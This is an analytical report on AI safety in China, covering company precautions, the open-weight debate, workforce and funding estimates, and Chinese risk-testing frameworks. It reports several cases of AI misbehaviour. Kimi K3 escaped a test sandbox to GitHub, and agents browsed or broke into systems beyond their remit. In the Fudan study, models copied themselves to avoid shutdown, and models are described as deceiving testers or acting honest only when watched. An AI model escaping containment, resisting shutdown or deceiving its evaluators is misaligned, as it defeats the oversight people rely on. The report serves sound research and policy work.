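Tencent tried to limit what its model Hy4 could do by restricting its training data. When it released Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent said that the model's cybersecurity training covered only defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. They also concluded that it could not meaningfully help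 with harmful biological experiments.

This precaution suits an open-weight model better than a refusal does, because a user cannot restore the missing knowledge just by removing a safeguard. A determined user could still retrain the model on the missing material. Tencent may also find it harder to keep hacking skills out of later models if it wants them to be excellent programmers, since a program that can understand and change complex code can often find flaws in it. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Zhipu had not built GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that its hacking skills emerged as the company trained it on longer and more varied programming tasks.

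In October, shortly before the release, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said that its own models were not responsible and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It promised tighter control over agents' internet access.

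In October, Moonshot took a step similar to Tencent's and reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That summer, the previous model, Kimi K3, had left a test environment run by the American firm Frontier Security. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) distinguishes the firm from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose software the firm had used to build the environment.

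ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is weaker evidence of concern about severe risks than its name suggests. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says the department ranks alongside the video app Douyin and Seed, the division that develops ByteDance's models. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department grew out of a data team, and TechNode lists its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. It may do more than that, but TechNode mentions no work on loss of control or weapons.

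### Who publishes what

The companies differ widely in what they disclose. Tencent has disclosed the most, in an 81-page "system card" (a report on a model's abilities, risks and tests) for Hy4. Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card.

| Company | Risk framework with thresholds | Dangerous-capability results | Other steps in 2026 |
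|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Promised in Seoul, absent from METR's 2025 list | Hacking scores for GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights by two weeks |
| Tencent | None reported | System card for Hy4, with outside tests | Left offensive hacking out of training |
| DeepSeek | None reported | Commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape control | Monitored and contained agents in training |
| Moonshot | None reported | None reported | Reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities |
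| Alibaba | None reported | None reported | Added guardrails and kept its strongest model closed |
| ByteDance | None reported | None reported | Formed a data and safety department |

Some companies may have such documents but not publish them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards, according to Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (October 2026). The review found that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones and face less scrutiny, including from their own employees. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that companies might not report such incidents publicly.

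Zhipu's published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 serve both as a warning to regulators and as advertising to security companies. A threshold would be more informative, because Zhipu would have to commit to acting on a bad score before knowing how much money the model might make.

Commercial self-interest doesn't fully explain what companies do about safety. Tencent gave up some usefulness by leaving out penetration testing, in which security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Companies may also want to demonstrate good practices before new rules take effect, since officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI.

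### The argument over open weights

Chinese companies' most consequential safety decision is whether to release a model's weights. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping encouraged them to release weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that he spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" in the same speech in which he asked for AI to remain under human control.

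Supporters of open weights think the two aims are compatible. Outsiders can inspect a model without relying on its developer's account of the tests, and defenders can run it themselves, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke in. Zhipu defended GLM-5.3 similarly, saying that an open world also needed "an open shield".

They also argue that open models spread the benefits of AI to countries that cannot build their own. Participants in a discussion at Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security and strategy, asked how far such models could count as global public goods. Events in June 2026 strengthened the case for open models. South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* recounts that Anthropic abruptly suspended access to its flagship models, citing an American export control directive, and that Zhipu launched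 GLM-5.2 shortly afterwards. A hospital or ministry that runs a downloaded model does not have to worry about a foreign government cutting it off.

Chinese companies also have commercial motives for releasing open-weight models. Graham Webster points out in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a free model brings a start-up attention, investors and talented staff. Chinese companies are also short of chips and struggle to serve many customers while training their next model. If users run the model themselves, the company needs fewer chips.

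Opponents object that nobody can recall a released model, and that a criminal can benefit from the same independence that attracts the hospital. *Security Stress Test*, an examination of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, explains why this is worse than an ordinary software flaw. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once and suspend those who abuse it. If someone finds a way around an open model's safeguards and shares it, the method works on every existing copy indefinitely. The safeguards may also be incomplete at release, as CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found with GLM-5.2.

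How much this matters now depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the performance gap at about 15 per cent in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. While the gap lasts, defenders can use stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model that can exploit them. British and American government testers still placed Kimi K3 well below the best models at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But companies trying to catch up would remove this protection if they succeeded, and Zhipu claimed a month later to have nearly done so. The gap also offers no protection against a model that is dangerous in itself, however far it trails the leaders.

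Some companies have already begun to hedge on open release. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot technicians said in May that their research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance releases some of its models openly and keeps others closed. Companies may therefore close their most valuable models for commercial reasons, whatever they or the government conclude about safety.

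Beijing has not required companies to stop releasing open-weight models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes the new export controls on AI in October as "not the end of open weight". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, officials may instead introduce a system that treats models differently depending on their risk.

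## How many people work on AI safety in China, and who pays them

Perhaps 100 people in China work mainly on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. This is a rough estimate from numbers of papers and research groups, since nobody seems to have published a head count. The true figure could easily be half or double that. Many more people work on AI *anquan* in its everyday sense, which means keeping forbidden content out of chatbots and protecting computers from hackers.

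| Kind of work | People in China, best guess | Plausible range | Closest Western figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content control and cybersecurity for AI products | Tens of thousands | 6,000 to 180,000 | None |
| Publishing research on the safety of frontier AI | 1,000 | 300 to 2,700 | 750 to 14,400 (English-speaking countries) |
| Working mainly on catastrophic risk or loss of control | 100 | 50 to 200 | 1,250 to 3,000 (posts that charity could pay for) |

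### The working behind the estimates

The CAC's register of AI services is the best starting point for estimating how many people work on content control. *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts more than 6,000 filings. Each requires a safety report of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. If each filing occupies one person, about 6,000 people do this work. The upper estimate is based on a claim by BotSmart, a company that sells help with filing, that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024. At an assumed 500,000 yuan of revenue per worker, that would be about 180,000 people. BotSmart gains from making the market look large, and ChinaTalk considers its numbers inflated, so the actual number of workers is probably well below 180,000.

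The number of researchers is easier to estimate because they publish. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). At that rate, there would be 684 a year. If each paper has five to eight authors and each author appears on two to four papers a year, the number of different people is between about 850 (684 × 5 ÷ 4) and 2,700 (684 × 8 ÷ 2). Some of them will have helped with one experiment and returned to other subjects. A stricter count would include only members of the 28 "key research groups" that Concordia AI identified, or about 300 people if the average group has ten.

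The estimate of 100 specialists in severe risks is the weakest of the three. If one to five people in each key group spend most of their time on such risks, those groups have 28 to 140 specialists. Adding 20 to 60 people at Concordia AI, policy institutes and testing firms gives a range of roughly 50 to 200. Nick Corvino, who ran the 2024 survey of students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that there were only a handful of positions outside an underfunded PhD track. If he is right, the lower half of the range is more likely.

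Comparisons with the United States and Britain are rougher still. Nobody seems to have applied Concordia AI's rules to American or British papers, and there is no separate figure for Britain. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, guesses in *Nathan Goes to China* that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. If "a few hundred" means 300, the assumptions used for China give between 750 and 14,400 researchers in those countries. That range is too wide to show whether China is behind, or by how much.

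Funding is a better guide to the number of specialists in severe risks. Corvino estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, which could pay for 1,250 to 3,000 full-time posts, assuming each costs $200,000. Some of the money buys computing time or supports people outside the United States and Britain, but the estimate also excludes safety staff employed by companies and governments. Even if only half the money paid for posts, the low estimate would be about 600 people, three times the highest estimate for China. The gap between China and the West therefore seems much smaller in published papers than in the number of people who can make a career of working on severe risks.

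### How Concordia AI selects papers

Concordia AI's database is the only long series on Chinese safety research. It recorded an average of 6 papers a month for seven months from April 2023, then nearly 15 a month in the six months before its report *The State of AI Safety in China* came out in May 2024. The July 2026 edition, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, lists about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. These later figures are for single months, which vary more than averages, but output has roughly quadrupled in two years.

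To enter the database, a paper or preprint needs a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and must concern frontier models, which Concordia AI takes to mean mainly large models or AI built for scientific research. It must also fall into one of several areas:

- alignment, or getting models to behave as people intend;
- robustness, or resistance to attacks and manipulation;
- systemic safety, which includes cyberattacks, scientific misuse, deepfake detection and watermarks for machine-written text;
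- monitoring, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain what happens inside a model.

These rules can make the community look larger than it is. A paper on watermarks, or on whether a chatbot respects Chinese values such as harmony, counts the same as one on a model that tries to gain power. "Chinese" is also a loose label. ByteDance's Responsible AI team was among the key groups in 2024, although the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. Another key group belonged to Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. And if Chinese researchers are writing more papers about large models in general, some of the growth would have happened without any increase in concern about safety.

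Concordia AI's rules also exclude research on smaller models. This particularly affects interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its answers), because much of that research uses small models. A database of technical papers also omits lawyers, policy scholars like Xue Lan, and engineers whose employers keep their safety work private. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, were presumably containing misbehaving agents long before they published anything about it.

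The number of key groups is also easy to misread. In 2024 Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if one of these people had guided at least three frontier-safety papers. This was a stricter test than before, so the total fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 even though output more than doubled. Concordia AI dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

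The later rise from 11 to 28 may exaggerate growth for the opposite reason. If the threshold is still three papers, more groups will meet it as publishing increases generally, including laboratories that work mostly on other things.

Most of the groups have strong leaders. In 2024, eight of the 11 had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2 per cent of the field by citations. Concordia AI called these measures incomplete and slow to change. They cover a researcher's whole career, so they are a better measure of talent than of the quality of the safety papers.

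### The main groups and what they do

Universities house 20 of the 28 key groups, and state-backed institutions do much of the testing and standard-setting.

- **Shanghai AI Lab** co-authors about one in ten papers in the database. It built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions covering biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and manipulation, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. It also develops the InternLM models.
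- **Tsinghua University** has several separate teams. One, under Huang Minlie, works on conversational AI, and another has studied how altered images can fool chatbots. The university's Institute for AI International Governance works on policy and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI also opened a safety hub.
- **Peking University** is home to Yang Yaodong, who works on alignment, including methods for using weaker models to correct stronger ones. Another team there has tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity.
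- **Fudan University's** language group studies how to make models forget selected information and how to keep them safe when they use software tools.
- **Tianjin University's** language group has built tests for self-awareness and power-seeking.
- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** trains models and does some safety research. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by an American think tank, judges that its greatest contribution is probably international, through its conferences and its part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
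- **CAICT** tests models for companies. In 2026 it invited developers to register for assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.
- **TC260's working group on AI safety** writes standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, a police research institute and two cybersecurity bodies. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that its first meeting was in March 2026, and that Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks.

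Concordia AI is unusual because it is outside both the state and the universities. CnAISDA does not add to the total number of people, since its members already work for other institutions.

The Tsinghua hub is one sign that the community wants to grow. Labenz attended the launch and heard speakers name as models two shared workplaces for safety researchers, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. The speakers counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide and planned to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing.

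### Why charities pay for so little

Most independent safety research in the West began with private donors. A few researchers could persuade one wealthy person to support an unpopular idea for years. China has 539 billionaires, worth a combined $2.2 trillion, so one donor could fund a lot of safety research. Corvino argues that China's charity regulations explain why this hasn't happened there.

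Under the Charity Law of 2016, charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private money for schools, hospitals and poor families, but it does not want charities to set their own political agenda. These rules don't ban research on AI safety, but donors can be less sure of official approval when they fund warnings about a technology the state is promoting than when they support a hospital.

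The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, restricts foreign funding. A foreign non-profit must register a representative office or carry out temporary activities through a Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. Corvino cites Shawn Shieh of the British think tank ODI, who found that many Chinese non-profits had once received 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad, but came to receive the same share from Chinese sources in the years after the law. An American foundation that wanted to pay for researchers in Beijing would therefore need a Chinese institution willing to take responsibility for them before the police.

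Charitable giving is also small in China. Chinese organisations received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, or about 27 times as much. American billionaires have only about four times the total wealth of Chinese billionaires, so a shortage of rich people does not explain the difference. Scandals have made many people suspicious of charities, and in 2023 companies provided 77 per cent of donations in China and individuals only 22 per cent. In the United States, individuals gave 67 per cent and companies 7 per cent. Companies answer to shareholders and regulators, so they are less likely than an individual with unusual interests to fund research on catastrophic risks.

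Health received 37 per cent of Chinese donations in 2023 and education 25 per cent. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, about $2 billion. To match Corvino's estimate of Western giving to AI safety, Chinese donors would have to devote 12 to 30 per cent of their science donations to it. He expects the gap to grow because he thinks Western giving will pass $1 billion in 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make more of their staff and investors rich.

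Corvino concludes that independent AI safety in China has "basically no money". EconoTimes points out that the donation figures have no category for AI safety, so they don't show how much independent groups receive. Corvino also made the estimate for the West himself, and its upper end is more than twice its lower end. Still, the laws and the overall pattern of giving make his conclusion likely, and he reports no large Chinese donor who would disprove it.

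### State money and paying customers

The state pays for most of the rest, through university and laboratory budgets and research grants. In one early example, the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the 2021 article on AGI. There seems to be no public total for such grants, and one would be hard to calculate because a professor with a grant for "trustworthy AI" might use it to study biased loan decisions, deepfakes or models that deceive their testers.

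Local governments also support safety work indirectly. Many cities and districts reserve some AI subsidies for companies that have completed the CAC's filing. These subsidies can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of yuan, although companies often have to compete for them. They give start-ups a good reason to pay for the tests that the CAC requires, but not for any others.

Other businesses now sell these companies help with their filings. A ChinaTalk writer posing as a student entrepreneur contacted sellers on Taobao, a shopping website, who quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan ($2,000 to $11,000) to handle a filing for a generative AI service. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the whole fee if the CAC rejected them. Because customers are paying for approval, sellers have little reason to look for dangers the CAC has not asked about.

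Larger firms offer more serious tests. RealAI, where Zhang Bo is chief scientist, attacks models to find weaknesses, monitors them after release and does research on loss of control. It has signed a cooperation agreement with the AI company SenseTime, but would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has. NetEase has tested Zhipu's models for dangerous capabilities before release. BotSmart, which helps companies with filings and tests models for "ideological alignment", also sells an electronic pen that translates text, so its safety business may not be enough to support it.

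This market could grow quickly if officials changed their requirements. Regulators have so far done little when leading Chinese models have done badly on tests for weapons misuse. If companies became liable for whatever their agents do, they would need testers who can provoke bad behaviour before customers do. The mandatory standard for agents could create more safety jobs than any charity is likely to, if it requires such tests. Growth would be slower if companies could keep building on models that have already passed review, because they would need to do less testing themselves.

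### One graduate's options

For a computer science graduate in Beijing who wants to spend her career making sure people can always shut down an advanced AI system, the closest option is a doctorate in one of the university groups. If her supervisor agrees, she could study the problem for several years on a student's income. She would also need to publish in good journals or at conferences, which favours questions she can answer with a model she can download. Afterwards she would compete for a small number of academic posts.

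Shanghai AI Lab might hire a safety researcher, but it also needs people to improve its models, and her managers would decide which work she did. TC260's working group has few seats, and they go to established figures. An AI company would pay better and might let her work on containing misbehaving agents, as engineers at DeepSeek do, but she would be working on the failures that cost her employer money. At a firm that sells filing services, she could spend most of her time on blocked words and questions about Taiwan.

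If she started a non-profit instead, she would have to register it, accept supervision and find a donor. The donor would probably be a company, and companies in China give mainly to health and education. If a foundation in California offered her a grant, she would need a Chinese partner to receive it. A graduate with the same idea in San Francisco could join a small non-profit straight from university, or ask one of several foundations to fund a new one. The simplest choice for the Beijing graduate may be to move to San Francisco, London or Singapore.

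Corvino met many ambitious people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. He says graduates who care about AI risk are still expected to get a "real" job eventually, and the subject becomes more of a hobby. The estimate of 100 specialists is therefore closer to a measure of how many people can get paid to do this work than of how many are interested in it.

The shortage also means that the people who stay in the field are mostly professors and their students, who have careers to protect. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance that AI would destroy humanity, as researchers in California often do. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor also called *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about an AI race, "too political".

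### Whether state laboratories can replace charities

There is a good case that China doesn't need Western-style charities to support AI safety research. State-backed laboratories have computers, permanent staff and access to officials, and they don't depend on a few billionaire donors. Zhou Bowen can take a finding from Shanghai AI Lab to the working group that writes national standards, while a small non-profit in Berkeley would have to lobby for years to do the same. Universities have also made the subject respectable, and Labenz thinks Chinese academics took it up faster than American ones did. The number of papers grew about ninefold in three years without large private donations.

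Corvino agrees that the state-backed work is valuable, but objects that none of the large institutions exists mainly for safety, so safety has to compete with their other work for money and staff. Zhou, for example, directs a laboratory that releases models and also chairs the group that writes safety standards for models. He may well handle both jobs honestly, but a strict standard would create extra work for his own engineers. Western AI companies have the same conflict of interest, which is one reason independent testers are useful.

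State laboratories are also less suited to ideas that sound foolish. When Corvino became interested in AI safety in 2019, much of what researchers now discuss openly still sounded like science fiction. Small Western organisations could work on it whether or not a ministry considered it important. A young researcher in a hierarchical institution first has to convince her superiors, who have more to lose if the idea turns out to be silly.

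The research partly supports Corvino's view. Labenz found that many Chinese papers closely resembled earlier Western work on models that copy themselves, deceive people or recognise when they are being tested. Slides at the Tsinghua launch credited organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which are independent groups of a kind that China lacks. State institutions have thus been good at expanding a subject after others established it, and foreign donors have in effect paid for some of the early exploration. Chinese researchers can read the results for free, so the lack of domestic charities matters less than it otherwise would.

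Not all of this work is imitation, though. At an event connected with the World AI Conference in July 2026, Labenz saw a Chinese team present a way to confine dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model, which a developer could then switch off or remove. He thought the idea was essentially the same as one that Anthropic and the American company AE Studio published that month, and that the team had reached it independently. An earlier version of the American method had been public since 2024, so the Chinese team may have known of it. If the technique works, it would be especially useful in China, because developers could remove the dangerous parts before releasing a model's weights.

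## How Chinese laboratories test models for severe risks, and what they find

Chinese researchers are good at testing whether a model will help someone do harm. Like researchers elsewhere, they have more trouble testing whether a model could escape its operators' control. This difference is visible in the tests themselves, but not in the number of papers. Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and CAICT publish most of the important tests.

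### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for deciding how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the method to 18 models in seven areas:

- cyber offence, or breaking into computers;
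- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception and scheming, which includes hiding abilities during a test;
- uncontrolled AI research and development;
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without supervision;
- collusion, in which several AI agents work together to defraud people.

For each danger, the researchers ask where people will use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and what abilities the model would need. A chatbot that knows a lot about viruses is a smaller risk inside one hospital than on a public website. The researchers use the answers to draw two lines. A red line is an outcome nobody should accept. A yellow line is a specific threat scenario that could lead to that outcome, so it works as an early warning.

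A model that crosses neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is lower. A model gets a separate zone for each area, so it can be green for hacking and yellow for persuasion.

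DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 685 billion parameters, but R1 reasons at length before it answers. R1 scored 50.3 on GAIA, a test of tasks that take several steps and require tools, while V3 scored 20.0. On programming contest problems, R1 scored 47.9 and V3 scored 35.8. A model that is better at programming may also be better at hacking, so the lab gave the models "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must get into a server and find a hidden piece of text. It also asked them to find a weakness and write a working attack on their own. None of the 18 models crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, so R1 was green in that area despite its higher scores. Under the framework, DeepSeek could release R1 and keep monitoring it.

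The results for biology and chemistry were less clear. The lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed study before claiming anything further. A company with a closed model could respond by checking its customers, but DeepSeek can't do this with R1 because its weights are public. Concordia AI returned to this problem with Zhipu in November 2026, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

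None of the models the lab tested in 2025 crossed a red line. Most were rated yellow for persuasion, and most were rated green for self-replication and deception, apart from some reasoning models. The lab also noticed that newer models tended to score lower on safety for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

Two limits of the tests make these results less reassuring. The closed American models included OpenAI's small o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were not their makers' most capable models. The test for uncontrolled AI research covered only whether a model appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing different ones, so a green result is little evidence about whether a model could speed up the development of its successors.

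The lab released an incremental update, F1.5, in February 2026. The new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also proposes practical ways to reduce the risks. On AI45Lab, its website for this work, the lab recommends retesting models at intervals. This is sensible because a zone describes one version of a model at one time. In the same month, Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing published its own test suite, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), so Shanghai AI Lab is no longer the only Chinese laboratory publishing such tests.

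### Concordia AI's risk index

Shanghai AI Lab tests a group of models and writes a long report. Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to follow models over time. The platform's first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

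Each model gets a capability score and a safety score for each danger. The capability tests measure what it could do, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure. The safety tests measure how it behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones. If two models refuse the same share of questions about pathogens, the one that knows far more biology has the higher index, because the answers it does give are more useful to a terrorist.

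A model can therefore become riskier even if its safety score does not fall. Concordia AI found this in reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but scored about the same on safety. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index recorded so far rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence and 17 per cent for chemical risks. Because this record can never fall and a single reckless release can raise it, it is a better measure of the riskiest model available, which a criminal would choose, than of the typical model.

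The individual tests are easier to interpret. In one year the top score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7, while the top score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges rose from 25 to 40, so models were much better at single steps of an attack than at whole attacks. In biology, four models did better than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, compared with 79 for humans.

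Safeguards had not kept up with these abilities. Only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful biological questions in one test, and 35 per cent refused less than 20 per cent. Another test used 31 ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80.

Loss of control is harder to score, because testers can't simply count refusals. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities and intentions. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30 per cent scored below 50. But a model may lie under pressure without having any aim of its own. A model that recognises the test may also behave honestly only during the test, a problem TC260 described in 2026.

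Concordia AI reported that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. One likely reason is that harmful answers are easier to fix than deception. If a model explains how to make a poison, the company can train it to refuse and then test the next version with the same question. Nobody has an equally simple way to train a model not to deceive its testers, because the training may only teach it to deceive them better.

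Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the increases of 17 to 50 per cent in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports found increases, but treating their figures as a single trend would be unreliable because some of the larger rise may come from changes to the platform rather than to the models.

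### Whether two American companies explain the gap

American models often look safer than Chinese ones in such comparisons. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Future of Life Institute collected the following scores in *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) as part of its work grading AI companies. The maximum is 1, and higher scores indicate safer models.

| Developer | Model | Average | System and operational risks |
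|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| xAI | Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The five American models average 0.74 and the three Chinese models 0.61, a gap of about 0.13. Excluding OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lowers the American average to 0.62, which removes more than nine-tenths of the gap.

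This calculation favours the Chinese models, because it removes the best two from the other side and none from theirs. Removing Alibaba's model as well lowers the Chinese average to about 0.52 and brings back a gap of 0.10. The two companies also account for less of the gap in system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks. That gap is 0.26 with them and 0.10 without them, so they account for about three-fifths of it.

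Among these eight models, a developer's nationality was a poor guide to its model's safety, though eight are too few to draw confident conclusions about the two countries. Alibaba did better than Google and Meta, and an American company had the lowest average. Concordia AI's 2025 results fit this pattern. Claude and GPT models had consistently low risk indices. Misuse risk peaked early for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

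### What CAICT tests

CAICT has tested models for cybercrime risks, the kind of harm that worries it most. In July 2025 it assessed 15 coding models from Alibaba (nine), Zhipu (four) and DeepSeek (two), and rated most of them medium or high risk.

*AI Safety in China* gives detailed results that explain the poor ratings. When people without expertise asked the models for attack code, 32.7 per cent of attempts produced working code, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real damage without changes. When requests were worded in more advanced ways, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted in 53.7 per cent of cases.

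PACEbench, a test by researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and two other institutions, seems to contradict this result. It required models to attack networks of several computers with real defences. The seven models tested could exploit some single weaknesses, but did much worse on the complex networks, and none got past a firewall built to protect websites. The researchers concluded that such models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. Both results can be right, because a model that writes useful code for a criminal may be unable to carry out the whole crime. But the PACEbench conclusion now looks outdated, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a year later.

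CAICT's wider programme is harder to judge. Jeffrey Ding wrote in ChinAI in March 2026 that he had been wrong to think the CAICT benchmark had shrunk, because he had missed the coding tests, but the results CAICT published in 2025 did leave out power-seeking. The benchmark's 2.0 edition, released in February 2026, added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the list of risks. The first 2026 results covered agents on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse harmful tasks. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest.

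### The claim that models could copy themselves

The most famous Chinese result, and one of the most disputable, concerns whether an AI system can make a working copy of itself without human help. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported tests of two such systems in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The four researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, based one system on a Llama model from Meta and the other on a Qwen model from Alibaba. They reported that the Llama system succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the Qwen system in 90 per cent, and that the systems could also use copying to avoid a shutdown and create a chain of copies.

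The study's title helped it attract press coverage around the world, as did its warning that AI systems might one day "form an AI species" and collude against people. That warning goes far beyond the experiment, because making a copy is only one step in an escape. The system would also have to obtain other machines, keep them running and avoid being found. Both models were open-weight, whereas a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the company that guards them.

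In a 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan team argued that its test was the first to cover self-replication from beginning to end. Earlier evaluations had divided the process into smaller tasks and found that models lacked the planning and persistence for some of them. Testing the whole process is useful because a model might fail an artificial exercise and still find another way to the goal. But a complete copy is weaker evidence about the real world if the test leaves out the hardest obstacles.

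Shanghai AI Lab's report conflicts with the Fudan result. Fudan had placed two models, a Llama and a Qwen, over a red line. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab included the same versions among its 18 models and found that only some reasoning models had left the green zone, its safest, for self-replication. Neither of the two is a reasoning model, so both were in the green zone.

The laboratories probably disagree more about the meaning of "red line" than about the models. The Fudan researchers considered the line crossed if a model could copy itself. Shanghai AI Lab reserves the term for an unacceptable outcome, and considers the model's environment and the threat as well as its ability. This definition is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to stop a release. The Fudan study was still a valuable warning, because it drew attention to an ability that few people had expected in such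 modest models. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Chinese researchers have since tried to quantify the risk that agents will replicate themselves. Measuring that risk is more useful than testing only whether agents can replicate.

### How the testers compare with foreign ones

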